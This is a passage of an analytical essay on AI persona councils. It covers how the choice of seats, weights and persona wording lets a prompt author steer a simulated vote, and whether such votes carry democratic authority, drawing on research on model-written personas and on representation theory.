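Once the author has chosen how to divide society, some groups may still be left off the council, often for practical reasons. *ECHO* (2025), a method for anticipating the harms of AI systems, gives the example of software that screens job candidates in place of a human-resources manager. A model listed the people who shape or are affected by such software, including developers, data scientists, marginalised applicants, applicants' families and labour unions. The researchers then kept four, "for clarity and survey feasibility": applicants, marginalised applicant groups, the developer and the hiring company.

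*ECHO* uses these stakeholders in a survey, not a vote. If they held seats, two would belong to people the software judges and two to the organisations that make or use it, so a dispute between the two sides would probably end in a tie, which a union seat could break. The researchers had an ordinary reason to shorten the list, but the vote would still depend on that omission.

A prompt author who accepts an existing electorate is still making a choice. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) is about software that judges whether online comments are toxic. Developers usually train such software on labels from many people and use the majority label. Gordon and colleagues calculated that the people who had labelled a large set of comments, in effect a jury that nobody had deliberately picked, were on average 74 per cent White.

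"Jury Learning" replaces the majority's verdict with that of a jury the user composes. Its program predicts how each individual labeller would judge a new comment, and the user allocates 12 seats by race, gender and politics. When 16 moderators of online communities composed juries, non-White jurors had 2.9 times their previous share of the seats and non-binary jurors 31.5 times. On average, these juries' verdicts differed from a standard classifier's on 13.6 per cent of comments. Some of that difference may come from modelling individuals instead of the majority, because the method changed as well as the jurors. The affected comments were also more divisive, with pairs of labellers disagreeing on them 46.4 per cent of the time, compared with 37.2 per cent for the rest.

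### How many seats, and with what weight

In the housing example, an author can turn the tie between owners and renters into a win for the plan by giving private renters and social renters a seat each. Only six renters oppose the plan, so if each group has 20 members, a majority of both must support it. The two groups do have different landlords and different rights. But an author could just as easily split the owners instead, into those with and without a mortgage, which would defeat the plan if both groups had a majority against it.

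Weighting the seats by population is not a neutral remedy. It makes the tenure council reject the plan by 60 to 40. This method counts the 18 owners who support the plan as opponents and the six renters who oppose it as supporters, so 52 supporters become 40. Weighting the age seats produces a larger defeat, 70 to 30.

The possible distortion grows when an author can choose both the groups and their number. *Tradeoffs in Hierarchical Voting Systems* (2021) calculates how few voters can control a two-stage majority vote. In a direct vote among 81 people, a majority is 41. With three groups of 27, 28 people are enough if 14 of them are in each of two groups. With nine groups of nine, 25 are enough if five of them are in each of five groups. The number needed is smallest when there are as many groups as people in each group. Politicians who gerrymander, or redraw electoral districts to gain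 seats, usually have to work with a map, while someone writing a seat list can divide people by any attributes.

Council members with equal seats can also have unequal influence. *DOCKET* (2026), a test of AI comments on proposed US federal regulations, uses seven personas: industry, labour, advocacy, expert, government, law firm and individual. Each drafts claims about the same proposal, and the researchers pool the claims. They weighted the personas equally because equal weights are easy to interpret, and didn't try to match the real population of commenters. But the law-firm persona tends to write 15 to 30 claims, while the individual and advocacy personas tend to write 10 to 20. The researchers didn't correct for this, so the law firm has more influence on the pooled measures. The same could happen in a council whose moderator condenses everything the members write into one recommendation.

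A seat may also have no influence. In *Can AI agents make law?*, the adversarial Hegemon has one vote in six, so it can't defeat a provision alone. Statistical tests found no difference in the mix of themes between constitutions written with and without the Hegemon. A reader who sees an opponent on the seat list might wrongly credit the constitution with surviving opposition. The program also runs its agents in alphabetical order by file name, so renaming a persona's file may change when that persona speaks.

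### What each persona is said to care about

Two prompts could describe an owner in the housing example. One reads, "You own your home, and most of your savings are in it." The other reads, "You own your home, and your grown-up children can't afford to live nearby." Both are true of many owners, but the first gives the persona a reason to oppose new housing and the second a reason to support it. If the owner's vote changes from no to yes, the council with one seat per tenure group passes the plan by two votes to none, even though its seats are the same.

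A persona's effect on an agent's vote depends on how the persona is worded. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (2026) cites research in which persona variables explained only a small share of the variation in subjective judgements of text, although persona prompts modestly shifted the model's answers. A bare label such as "renter" may therefore do little to determine a vote. Stating a position has a much stronger effect. In the Korean debates, a one-line reminder of their side was enough to stop GPT-6 Sol's agents from changing sides.

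Checking a persona's wording doesn't necessarily limit the author's influence. In *The Deliberative Deficit*, a model picks each persona's five main priorities from a fixed list and marks whether the persona endorses or doubts each one. This can show that the description conveys what the author intended, but the people it represents might choose a different five. No persona can have a priority that is missing from the list.

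### What the list leaves out

Every seat list in the housing example leaves out the people who would move into the new homes. They aren't residents yet, so no division of the 100 residents by age or tenure includes them. An author who pictures the town as its current residents will not notice the gap, and the personas have no particular reason to mention it.

The ballot can leave out positions as well as people. Some of the 48 opponents might accept a smaller plan, and some supporters might prefer one, but a vote for or against the original plan doesn't record either view. An agent can propose an amendment in discussion, as the nurse did on the ventilator panel, but the agents can vote on it only if the prompt author allowed for amendments.

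### When the seat list has little effect

Some councils produce much the same result whoever sits on them. *AGORA* holds a transit network, its passengers and the planning software fixed, and varies only which eight of 64 personas attend a meeting. The eight kinds of meeting include affluent older car owners, people who depend on public transport, and a group chosen to be representative. About 45 per cent of the seats at the transit-dependent meeting would have to go to personas from a different income group to match the full pool. The figure is about 16 per cent even for the representative meeting, because eight seats can't exactly reproduce the mix of 64 personas.

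Average outcomes, such as passengers' travel costs, varied little between the meetings. Representative meetings tended to do better on the worst outcomes and on fairness between groups. In the runs without deliberation, who attended made no difference. Part of the explanation may be that *AGORA* gives its personas little room to disagree about the result. The process starts from a published route plan, a planning agent makes all the changes, and each round has a limit on edits. A vote for or against a housing plan has no such limits, and one seat can reverse it.

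Jang and colleagues also found that most debates ended in similar positions regardless of where they started, which limits how much the seat list can determine. If the model's default view overrides the personas, the prompt author still decides the vote by choosing the model, and the varied seat list makes the council look more representative than it is.

### Li and colleagues' model-written personas

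Writing hundreds of personas by hand takes time, so many authors have a model do it. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, tested what happens to simulated opinion as the model writes more of each persona. They compared four kinds, each with more model-written content than the one before:

1. Meta personas contain only age, sex, race and state. The researchers sampled them from US Census data on how these attributes occur together, without using a model.
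2. Objective tabular personas add attributes such as income, education, occupation and health insurance. A model fills in a form, mostly by choosing from fixed lists.
3. Subjective tabular personas add ideology, political views, religion, personality scores, lifestyle, mannerisms and quirks. The model writes some of these entries freely.
4. Descriptive personas are free-form life stories that a model writes from the four original attributes.

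The researchers sampled 1,000 meta personas for each state and had six open models write the other kinds from them, which gave about a million personas in total. The models included two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Each simulated voter received its persona, a multiple-choice question and instructions to choose the answer that best suited the persona and to avoid bias and "overly politically correct views". Other wordings meant to reduce bias made no substantial difference.

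The simulations covered the presidential elections of 2016, 2020 and 2024. For 2024, the paper maps results in which Llama 3.1 70B both wrote the personas and voted as them. In these results, the meta personas came closest to the real outcome. As the personas included more model-written content, the vote moved towards the Democrats, until Kamala Harris won every state with the descriptive personas. The 2016 and 2020 simulations shifted the same way, although the model's training data presumably included the results of those elections.

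Li and colleagues then ran each model's personas on all the other models. Model-written personas generally matched real results less well, whichever model wrote them and whichever model voted, so the drift was not limited to models reading their own personas. The simulated voters also had the right mix of ages, sexes and races in each state, because every kind of persona started from the same census sample. A council can therefore meet its demographic quotas and still vote quite differently from the real electorate.

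The drift went beyond elections. On 20 questions about climate, consumer choices, education, entertainment and technology, personas with more model-written content generally gave more progressive answers. They were more likely to choose a $35,000 car with lower emissions over a $25,000 one, the liberal arts over science and engineering, and the musical *La La Land* over the action film *Transformers*. There were no human answers to these questions, so the results don't show which personas were more accurate. The researchers also asked the personas 500 questions from the Pew surveys that Santurkar and colleagues had used, and reported how much the match with human answers varied between kinds of persona on each of 15 topics. The match depended on the kind of persona, but these results don't show that more detail always made it worse.

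One cause may be the personas' wording. An automatic analysis found that the more the model wrote, the more positive and subjective the descriptions became. The life stories from Florida often used words such as "love", "proud", "family" and "community", and rarely mentioned hardship. Li and colleagues think this optimism skews the answers, especially on social issues.

The form for subjective personas may let the model influence the election result more directly. The model uses it to choose each persona's ideology, from very liberal to very conservative, and political label (Democrat, Republican, Independent or Other), neither of which is in the census sample. If the model labels too many people Democrats, it has largely determined the result before anyone asks the personas how they would vote.

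The drift does not always go in the same direction. Another model, Yi-34B, leaned strongly right in a simulation of the 2020 election. That simulation used meta personas, which contain no model-written text, so the lean came from the model that cast the votes. The six main models are also now old, and all are open models.

#### Evidence in favour of detail

*Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025) reaches almost the opposite conclusion. More detailed and realistic profiles brought the distribution of simulated personality scores closer to the human one, and the paper attributes many common faults of simulated personality to a lack of detail. But the two studies measure different things. If most of the life stories a model invents are about proud, community-minded people, adding detail may help it vary its answers to a personality test and still push its votes in one direction.

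Li and colleagues object to invented detail, and cite research in which well-chosen information about people improved simulations. But their experiment doesn't include equally long personas built from real people's records, so it can't show how much of the drift came from invention rather than length. The Korean study found that adding life stories to demographic personas left the average error about the same but drastically changed some answers. So a prompt author has no general reason to expect more detail to make a council more accurate.

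### The model as second author

Even when an author has a model write the personas, somebody still picks the model, writes its instructions and accepts the result. In Li and colleagues' form, for instance, the model must choose each persona's ancestry from a list of 23 entries that a person drew up. The list has Mexican, Puerto Rican and Cuban but not Salvadoran, so a Texan persona whose parents came from El Salvador has to be given a different ancestry.

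*The Empty Chair* (2025) gives the model more freedom. GPT-4o reads a conversation between undergraduates about their university's sustainability policies and invents stakeholders who are missing from it. The prompt asks for three personas, excludes undergraduates, and requests an age, gender and income for each. The model chooses who they are, for example a cleaner, a professor and a local farmer. The system uses the personas to raise perspectives with real students, who can ignore them. If the personas had votes, the students would need to know why GPT-4o had picked these three, but the prompt doesn't ask it for a reason.

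Models can be good at naming the groups that a question affects. *From Argumentation to Deliberation* (2025) describes an evaluation in which an early version of ChatGPT listed the stakeholders for debate topics. Its lists were highly consistent with human judgement and left out few groups. A model's list can therefore help a prompt author notice a group they have forgotten. But people may agree on which groups a plan affects and still disagree about how many votes each should have. A human author can also shape the model's list through the prompt. The worked example in the evaluation's prompt, on whether young children should have access to the internet, names children and parents but not teachers.

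The two authors may also make different mistakes. In *The Good the Bad and the Uncanny*, a study of personas for software design, people asked models for less diversity unless the task told them to consider it. The models sometimes added diversity unprompted, but the extra attributes often had no meaningful effect on what the personas needed from the software. A council could likewise include a wheelchair user whose biography mentions the disability but whose arguments about housing are unaffected by it.

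Even when a real person supplies the instructions, the model remains a second author. *Habermolt* (2026) describes a system of delegate agents that interview their users and then deliberate for them. One test suggests that an agent sometimes expresses the model's own view of a topic instead of using what it knows about its user. The test can't show whether the fault lies in the interview, how the agent turns the interview into an opinion, what it stores, or which deliberations it chooses to join. A user can at least read the resulting opinion and object. When a model invents the persona, there is no such user, and if a human author accepts the model's text without reading it, nobody can explain why the persona holds its views.

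### Quotas in citizens' assemblies

The best objection to all this is that people who organise citizens' assemblies and stakeholder panels also choose the categories and set the quotas. *From Clicks to Consensus* (Kyi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure for an assembly. Organisers invite about 10,000 to 30,000 randomly chosen people. A lottery among those who accept fills between 30 and 200 places so that the members resemble the population in age, gender, social class and other characteristics. The organisers choose these characteristics, arrange the expert presentations, and exclude politicians and people with a personal or professional interest in the matter. In a town's housing dispute nearly every resident has some interest, so the organisers would have to decide which interests disqualify someone.

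Organisers may even set quotas for opinions. Kyi and colleagues propose assemblies to decide how personal data is used, and suggest balancing their members by attitudes to privacy as well as by demographics. Organisers of a stakeholder panel can have still more discretion, because they may choose which organisations take part. The objection is that if drawing up categories makes a persona council illegitimate, it must make these assemblies and panels illegitimate too.

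The objection is right that no assembly has a neutral list of categories. But an organiser who fills a quota with people has much less control over how they vote. Suppose that the town recruits ten residents by lot, either six owners and four renters or three young, four middle-aged and three old people. The expected number of supporters is

6 × 0.30 + 4 × 0.85 = 5.2

for the tenure quotas, and

3 × 0.80 + 4 × 0.45 + 3 × 0.33 = 5.2

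for the age quotas. Each panel could still go either way by chance, but on average both reflect the town's 52 per cent, whichever division the organiser prefers. Ten personas that vote with their group's majority would produce four votes for the plan with the tenure quotas and three with the age quotas, every time.

The calculation assumes that the people who accept the invitation are typical of their groups, which real recruiters can't guarantee, and that quotas are proportional to population. With five owners and five renters instead, expected support would rise to 57.5 per cent. So the organisers can affect the result through their choices, but they don't write the opinions of the people they recruit.

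A recruited person can also contradict the organiser. A homeowner may say that the question is badly framed, that the expert has left out the cost of drainage, or that owning a home has nothing to do with her vote. Kyi and colleagues cite research in which assembly members, working together, saw through attempts by powerful bodies to frame the issue. A persona can also surprise its author, as the consequentialist on the second ventilator panel did when it voted for the lottery. But a persona has only the prompt, the discussion and the model to draw on, so its surprises may contain a good argument but are not evidence of what any real homeowner thinks.

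### Personas built from survey records

Survey-based personas weaken this reply because their details come from real people, so the author doesn't have to guess what owners care about. If the author draws 60 owners at random from a survey of the town, about 18 of the records will come from owners who support the plan. Where a record includes a person's answer on housing, the persona can repeat that answer even if it contradicts the author's picture of owners. The silicon samples that matched voters best used backstories that included party and ideology.

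Basing personas on real people's records helps only with what those records supply. The Shin-Kori agents were based on real respondents, but their prompts left out the respondents' opinions on the reactors. The model filled in those opinions, and the initial majority depended on which model was used.

Councils usually deal with new proposals, and survey records don't show how respondents would answer on those or what they would say after hearing the other side. The author also still chooses the survey, the year and the columns that go into each prompt, and including tenure but leaving out age changes the person the model simulates. Survey records therefore improve the author's picture of who is in the town more than they improve the forecast of how those people would vote on something new.

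### Rigging and honest error

A prompt author rigs a council by choosing its seats or wording to obtain a particular decision. An honest author, who chooses them to represent the people concerned, may produce the same decision by mistake. The difference is the author's purpose, and ordinary reasons for choosing a group can come close to rigging. When Gordon and colleagues asked moderators why they had given some groups more say on their juries, seven mentioned relevant experience, six mentioned past harm or marginalisation, and three considered which groups they expected to find comments toxic. Nothing suggests that those three meant to cheat, but someone rigging a jury would also choose jurors by their expected verdicts.

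Simulation makes it easy to reach a wanted result without fabricating data, by choosing among set-ups. In *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, Cummins (2025) used 252 set-ups to generate answers for 85 people on two psychological scales. The set-ups varied in the model, its settings, how much demographic information the prompt gave, and whether the model answered the questions together or separately. The results differed substantially in how well they ranked the people, reproduced the spread of their scores and recovered the link between the scales. A set-up that did well on one of these measures often did badly on another.

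Cummins also repeated the third study by Argyle and colleagues, which compared the links between survey answers in GPT-3's simulated data and in human data. Across 66 alternative set-ups, the correlation between the simulated and human patterns ranged from 0.23 to 0.84. A researcher who ran only one set-up wouldn't know where in that range it fell, and a dishonest researcher could run them all and publish the most convenient result. Cummins warns that researchers with no good basis for their choices could reach "essentially any result".

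Suppose two authors each publish a council on the housing plan, with one seat per age group and a vote of two to one against. The first author wanted the plan to fail. She first gave seats to owners and renters, which produced a tie. She then split the renters into smaller groups, and the plan passed. Finally she tried age groups, which rejected it. The second author chose age groups on the first attempt, because the local argument had been about young people priced out of the town. The two transcripts could be identical, and checking the personas against a survey wouldn't expose the first author either, because every persona accurately represents its group's majority.

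Some transcripts contain clues that the prompt's author was dishonest, such as a renter persona that argues feebly or concedes at once. But models also produce caricatures and abandon positions when the author is honest. Better evidence lies outside the transcript, in the discarded seat lists, the number of runs and the date the author settled the list. Audits and disclosure can reveal some of it.

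The software that Gordon and colleagues built can search for the smallest change in a jury's composition that would reverse its verdict. For the tied council of one owner and one renter, adding one renter is enough to pass the plan. Knowing this gives an honest author reason to distrust the result, but it also shows a dishonest author which seat to add.

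## Whether a vote among personas has any authority

A city asks an AI council to choose between two tram routes. The council votes four to two for the one that runs past rented flats, with the tenant persona voting against. A real tenant on that route asks why she should accept the result. If the vote has authority, she has a reason to accept it even though she thinks it is mistaken, as she would after losing a referendum. Personas are often inaccurate, but that doesn't settle whether the vote has authority, because later models may be more accurate.

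A defender of the council could offer her this argument:

1. Every group that the decision affects has a seat.
2. Each seat says, and votes for, what its group would.
3. The voting rule treats the groups fairly.
4. A decision reached in this way gives everyone, including the losers, a reason to accept it.
5. So the tenant has a reason to accept the route.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise.

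### The four premises

The demand that every affected group have a seat comes from an older ideal, that a decision is legitimate when everyone subject to it takes part in deliberating about it. *Discursive Representation* (Dryzek and Niemeyer, 2008) cites the philosopher Joshua Cohen's classic statement of this ideal. Thousands of residents can't all deliberate, so the council substitutes groups for people. But the tenant is also a cyclist, the mother of a child at a school beside the line, and an employee of a shop that the building work would close for a month. Four personas might each represent one part of her and vote differently, but none of them has to weigh those parts against each other as she does. Whether every affected group has a seat also depends on which groups are listed, and the prompt author draws up the list.

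Whether each seat's answer matches what its group would say is partly a question of accuracy, and even Pew's detailed digital twins were often wrong. But "what its group would say" is unclear even for a perfect model. It could mean the opinion that most tenants hold today, the opinion they would hold after hearing the engineers, or the position of their association's elected chair. The first two can differ, since more than a third of the Shin-Kori panel was undecided at first and almost nobody was at the end. Anyone who defends the vote's authority has to pick one meaning and explain why the resulting position binds the tenants who disagree with it.

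A rule that gives each group one vote treats people unequally if the groups differ in size or in how far their members agree. Even if the author finds a rule without this fault, the tenant can still object that she never agreed to it, especially if she learns of the rule and the result on the same day. People who accepted the rule beforehand can't make that objection when they lose.

Even if the council's procedure is fair, the tenant still needs a reason to accept its result. Losers in an election have several: they had the same power as everyone else, they can campaign to reverse the decision, and they may have agreed to the system. The tenant has none of these. People abide by a fair coin toss when they have agreed to it, but if a stranger tosses a coin to decide whether trams should run past her window, its fairness gives her no reason to comply. Accuracy is the only reason that doesn't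 require her involvement. If the council is more likely than she is to find the best route, she may do well to defer to it.

The route still binds her if elected councillors adopt the recommendation, because they have the power to decide. It would bind her even if they had relied on a worse source of advice, though she would then have better grounds for complaint. The problem arises when they offer the vote itself as the justification, telling her that the residents' panel backed the route by four to two.

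### Authorisation and accountability

*The Concept of Representation* (Pitkin, 1967) is the standard account of what it takes to act for other people. It distinguishes four uses of the word "representation", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation*. A tenant persona fares quite differently under each.

| View of representation | What it looks at | The tenant persona |
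|---|---|---|
| Formalistic | How the representative got the position (authorisation), and whether constituents can punish or question them (accountability) | The prompt author appointed it, and tenants can do neither |
| Descriptive | How closely the representative resembles the represented | Possibly close, if tests against real tenants bear it out |
| Symbolic | Whether the represented accept it as standing for them | Unknown until somebody asks them |
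| Substantive | Whether it serves their interests | Sometimes, if it argues well |

The case for persona councils rests on their members' resemblance to the people they represent. Resemblance is a form of representation under this scheme, but it doesn't guarantee the other forms. For example, a tenant who matches the average tenant in every respect still has no authority to make commitments for the other tenants.

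A defender might say that accountability need not depend on the threat of losing office. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an alternative from the political theorist Jane Mansbridge, in which constituents choose someone who already shares their aims and expect explanations from that person, with sanctions only in the background. A persona can explain its vote, and this model doesn't require it to fear losing an election. But the persona is chosen by the prompt author rather than by constituents, and its explanations usually go to whoever commissioned the council.

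Election is not the only form of authorisation. Some theorists also count lotteries, such as those used to choose the members of a citizens' assembly. But a public body authorises that lottery and each resident has a chance of being drawn, whereas no tenant has any chance of becoming the tenant persona.

The closest historical precedent for a persona's seat is probably virtual representation, which Pitkin discusses in the thought of Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century politician. Birmingham elected no members of Parliament, but Burke held that Bristol's members represented it because they represented the trading interest, which Birmingham shared. He took interests to be objective, few in number and largely economic, with each locality having just one. A seat labelled "the tenants" needs a similar assumption, that the tenants' interest in the tram is one definite thing any competent analyst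 can work out without asking them, rather than something they define for themselves and may disagree about. Even if this holds, Bristol's merchants would suffer along with Birmingham's if their members misjudged trade, and could vote them out, whereas no group that shares the tenants' interest elects the persona or can replace it.

### Claims that a constituency can reject

Charities, activists and celebrities speak for people who never elected them, and it would be odd to dismiss them all. Dryzek and Niemeyer open with the singer Bono, who says he represents Africans with no voice and adds, "They haven't asked me to represent them."

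Saward's *The Representative Claim* takes such spokespeople seriously and studies how anyone comes to claim that they represent someone. Zieliński (2024) summarises such a claim as a performance in which a claim-maker presents a representative, and what it is supposed to represent, to an audience. On the tram council, the representative is the persona, the represented are the tenants and the audience is the city. The claim-maker is the person who labelled the seat "the tenants" and published the vote. That person is responsible for the claim, since the model only followed its instructions.

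Saward argues in *Making Representations* that a claim to represent people can gain some democratic legitimacy when the appropriate constituency accepts it under certain conditions, and that theorists should not make that judgment for them. On this view, neither theoretical argument nor an accuracy test can settle whether a persona council is legitimate. If a persona claims to speak for tenants, for example, the tenants have to know about the claim and be able to reject it. Their silence doesn't count as acceptance if the transcript is in an appendix that none of them has read.

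The city could post the persona's prompt, statements and vote to every flat on the route and ask the tenants whether they accept them. If most tenants did, the vote would have a much stronger claim to authority. But the city could then have asked the tenants about the tram directly. The persona's remaining advantage would be that people find it easier to correct a draft than to write a statement.

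*Representation as claims-making* (2010), a reply to Saward's article, warns that attention to performance can lead theorists to overlook responsiveness, and returns to Pitkin to restore it. The paper was about human politics, but its warning applies even more to personas, because readers tend to find model-written ones clear, consistent and pleasant. Tenants might accept a persona to represent them in March because it speaks well, then find in June that its opinion hasn't changed even though their rents have gone up.

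In *The Problem of Speaking for Others* (1991), the philosopher Linda Alcoff argues that a speaker's social position affects what their words mean and how others receive them. A privileged person who speaks for a less privileged group can therefore reinforce its silence, even when everything they say is true. Alcoff asks speakers to examine why they want to speak, how their position shapes what they say, whom they answer to and what effects their words have. She doesn't conclude that people should speak only for themselves, because that would let the privileged ignore everyone else. *Constructivism and the Logic of Political Representation* lists her among the early constructivists, who ask how the act of representing creates the relation between a representative and a constituency.

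A persona makes these questions harder to ask because it hides the speaker's position. The transcript shows a tenant saying "I", but not the consultant who wrote the prompt or the company that trained the model. Alcoff's question about effects is the easiest to answer. If the city invited tenants to its meetings before it had a tenant persona and stopped afterwards, the persona has given tenants less say, even if it argued their case well.

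### Seats for discourses

The strongest support for viewpoint seats comes from Dryzek and Niemeyer, who propose that assemblies represent discourses as well as people. They use "discourse" to mean a shared way of making sense of an issue, including assumptions about what exists, who can act, what motivates them and which relationships are natural, along with favourite metaphors. For example, they list four discourses on crime. Crime is understood as a product of the criminal's psychopathology, to be met with retribution; as a rational choice, to be met with deterrence; as a result of social causes, to be met with social policy; or as the act of dislocated individuals, to be met with restorative justice. A "Chamber of Discourses" would include articulate representatives of each.

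Dryzek and Niemeyer give several reasons for wanting such a chamber. Criticism from every side improves policies, regardless of how many people are on each side. Even a viewpoint that nobody holds can be useful, as the Catholic Church assumed when it appointed a devil's advocate to argue against candidates for sainthood. Allocating seats in proportion to popularity may do harm, because discussion tends to push a group further in the direction it already leans.

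They also argue that one person usually draws on several discourses. A government employee may prefer one party's platform on moral grounds but vote for its rival to protect her job. Her vote reflects only her concern for her job, whereas a chamber could represent both views. Since any issue has only a handful of discourses, a group small enough for real discussion can cover them all.

Much of this theory suits personas. Discourses exist largely in speech and writing, which language models learn from, so a model may be better at presenting a discourse than at estimating how many people hold it. Flattening also matters less, because each seat is supposed to present one coherent outlook. The consequentialist and the deontologist on the ventilator panel are easier to defend on this theory than on any theory about representing people.

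The theory doesn't extend to seats assigned by demographic group. Dryzek and Niemeyer warn against confusing discourses with groups defined by race, class or gender, and point out that several discourses may bear on women's interests. The theory also gives little support to counting votes. If seats don't reflect numbers of people, a tally of seats doesn't measure how many people agree, and it changes whenever an analyst merges two discourses or splits one. Dryzek and Niemeyer leave open the choice between voting, consensus and other rules because, in their view, a theory of representation is not a complete theory of democracy. Within existing governments, they mostly imagine the chamber as a complement to the legislature, though they can imagine it having more power in international settings that lack elections.

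#### What the selector has to do

Someone must decide which discourses exist. Dryzek and Niemeyer prefer to use Q methodology, which is laborious. People rank 35 to 60 statements about an issue by how much they agree with them. A statistical procedure called factor analysis then looks for patterns that many of the rankings share, and the researcher interprets each pattern as a discourse. Each person also gets a loading, which is the correlation between their ranking and the pattern. People with high loadings are good candidates to represent the discourse.

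In a study of Russia in the late 1990s, this method produced three discourses. People who held the first still believed in democracy despite its failures, those who held the second mourned the Soviet Union, and those who held the third wanted economic development under a disciplined autocracy. A student who described herself as a nonpartisan atheist and a construction worker who claimed not to care about politics fitted the autocratic discourse equally well, with loadings of 60 out of 100. Someone who relied on demographic intuition to write a council's personas would be unlikely to group those two together.

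Dryzek and Niemeyer admit that this seems to replace politics with social science, at the risk of "empowering an unaccountable social scientific elite". They ask a lot of the selector in return:

- Take the statements from ordinary political language, and cover the whole range of what people say about the issue.
- Leave the analyst as little discretion as possible, and use more than one method so that no discourse slips through.
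- Describe each discourse in plain words and ask the people who fit it whether the description is right.
- Let those people choose their representative.
- Make the analysts explain themselves at a hearing before citizens from the wider pool, and invite outsiders to comment on the list.

A prompt author could do nearly all of this. The persona pilot in *The Deliberative Deficit* did some of it, but used a model, rather than the people in its clusters, to check the descriptions.

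The representatives may change their minds, but they also have a duty to justify the change in terms that make sense within the discourse they came to represent. An environmentalist who stops talking about the intrinsic value of nature and starts citing its economic benefits may fail this test. The test is easy to apply to a persona when a program stores every message, but it is a weak one, because a model can write a plausible justification for almost any change. The Korean agents changed sides in sealed monologues about as much as in debates, so their stated reasons are poor evidence of what moved them. People rationalise too, but a human representative expects to hear from others who share the discourse.

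### A persona that predicts its group perfectly

Suppose the tenant persona always votes as a majority of the tenants would if they met, heard the evidence and took a vote, and years of comparison with real ballots have turned up no exception. If the city stops holding tenant ballots and uses the persona's vote instead, have the tenants voted?

There is a good case that a vote among personas has some authority. Votes matter largely because they make decisions depend on what people want, and a persona assigned the tenants' viewpoint would vote differently if the tenants wanted something else. Elected representatives can't promise that. Few tenants come to planning meetings, and those who do may not be typical, whereas the persona's vote also reflects what night-shift workers who never attend want. Relatives and doctors already choose for an unconscious patient by asking what the patient would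 have wanted, and most people think that is the right question.

One objection is that even a certain prediction of an act lacks the authority of the act itself. A shop that knows you would buy a coat still may not charge your card and send you the coat, because only your agreement transfers the money. Voting seems to work the same way, since it exercises a power that belongs to the voter. The unconscious patient is a weak precedent because nobody can ask her, whereas the city can ask the tenants. The city also controls when to run the persona and what to ask it. Tenants who hold a real vote can refuse to take part until the question changes. A perfect persona might predict their refusal, but the city could then choose not to run it.

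Pitkin questions whether a representative should imitate the person represented. She imagines going to a financial conference on behalf of Jones, who is bad with numbers. Jones would give up on the figures and probably decide badly, but she denies that his representative has a duty to do the same. Representing him means doing what he would want, or what is best for him, and these may conflict. A persona that copies its group faithfully also copies the group's mistakes. If it corrects them instead, its votes depend on somebody's idea of what is good for the group, and the tenants may want to know whose idea that is.

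The disagreement is about what votes are for. People who value votes only as a way to match decisions to preferences have no real objection to the perfect persona, and should equally accept replacing elections with a sufficiently accurate poll. Others think people are entitled to make a decision themselves, not just to get the one they would have made, and they will say that the tenants haven't voted. This second view fits ordinary practice better. Nobody takes office because of a poll, however accurate, and a candidate who would have won if her supporters had turned out still loses.

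The persona's output would still be excellent evidence of what the tenants want, and a city that ignored it should explain why. The output could even count as their vote if they agreed to that beforehand, which is roughly the idea behind delegate agents. But its authority would then come from their agreement, so a less accurate persona could have the same authority.

### Future people and animals

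Authorisation can't settle who should speak for those who are unable to give it. A new reservoir, for example, affects people who will be born in 2090 and the salmon in the river, and neither can appoint or reject a spokesperson. If the lack of authorisation disqualified a persona from speaking for them, it would disqualify every human too, and their interests would go unheard.

It hardly makes sense to say that a persona misplaces the views of future residents or salmon. Nobody can survey the residents of 2090, and the decision will affect what they are used to, what they value and even which people are born. Salmon have interests but no opinions about reservoirs. A salmon persona that pleads for its home is giving some person's view of what is good for salmon, and the use of the first person makes that harder to see.

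Burke's idea of an interest that exists apart from anyone's opinion fits salmon better than tenants, since a biologist can find out what water temperature kills salmon eggs whatever anybody thinks about it. A council could also seat a discourse that living people hold, such as the belief that nature has value in its own right, and label the seat accordingly. Dryzek and Niemeyer suggest something similar, "global sustainability tribunes" who would speak for sustainable development inside national governments. A human tribune has a clear advantage over a persona because other people can question and perhaps dismiss the tribune. If a city wants a model to help develop the case for future residents, a named person could present that case and answer for it.

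Deciding how many votes a seat for future people should have is harder. If votes were proportional to population, the people of the next thousand years would outnumber everyone alive today, and whoever wrote their persona would decide every vote. Giving them one seat in six is more modest but just as arbitrary. Living people with the power to decide may reserve a vote for future people, much as they may protect a forest in a constitution. The vote's authority would then come from the living people who created it, and they would have to justify its weight.

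### Majorities as a check on error

Some defenders compare the council to several doctors reading one scan. They hope a majority will catch a mistake that a single reader would miss, and they don't claim that the council represents anyone. On this view, the tenant should accept the route because the council is probably right.

The Condorcet jury theorem, which the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785, applies to a vote between two answers, one of them right. It requires that each voter have the same better-than-even chance of choosing the right answer, and that their errors be independent, meaning that one voter's error makes another's no more or less likely. Under these conditions, a majority of an odd number of voters is right more often than any one of them, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the number of voters grows.

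With three voters who are each right 70 per cent of the time, the majority is right if all three are right or if exactly two are:

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784

Three voters therefore raise the figure from 70 to 78 per cent, and eleven raise it to about 92. But a majority vote lowers accuracy when each voter is wrong more often than right. If each is right 40 per cent of the time, a majority of three is right about 35 per cent of the time.

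Copies of one model are not independent voters. They learned from the same text and have the same gaps, so if the model is wrong about how far tram noise carries, it will tend to be wrong in every seat. Suppose that on 80 per cent of questions all the copies give the same answer, which is right 70 per cent of the time, and that on the remaining questions they err independently. The accuracy of three copies is then

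0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.784 = 0.717

which is less than 2 points better than asking once. Even with an unlimited number of copies it can't exceed 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.76.

Using several models should help, but perhaps not much, because different models' answers agreed closely in *Expressing Social Emotions*. Varied personas may also help if they lead agents to examine different parts of a problem. A developer can test this by giving the agents questions with known answers and checking how often they get the same ones wrong. Discussion before the vote can make each agent better informed, but it can also spread one agent's mistake to the rest.

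A more basic problem with using viewpoint personas as jurors is that they aren't prompted to find the right answer. The deontologist on the ventilator panel isn't allowed to treat consequences as decisive, even if they are. The theorem assumes that voters lean towards the truth, not towards a side they were assigned.

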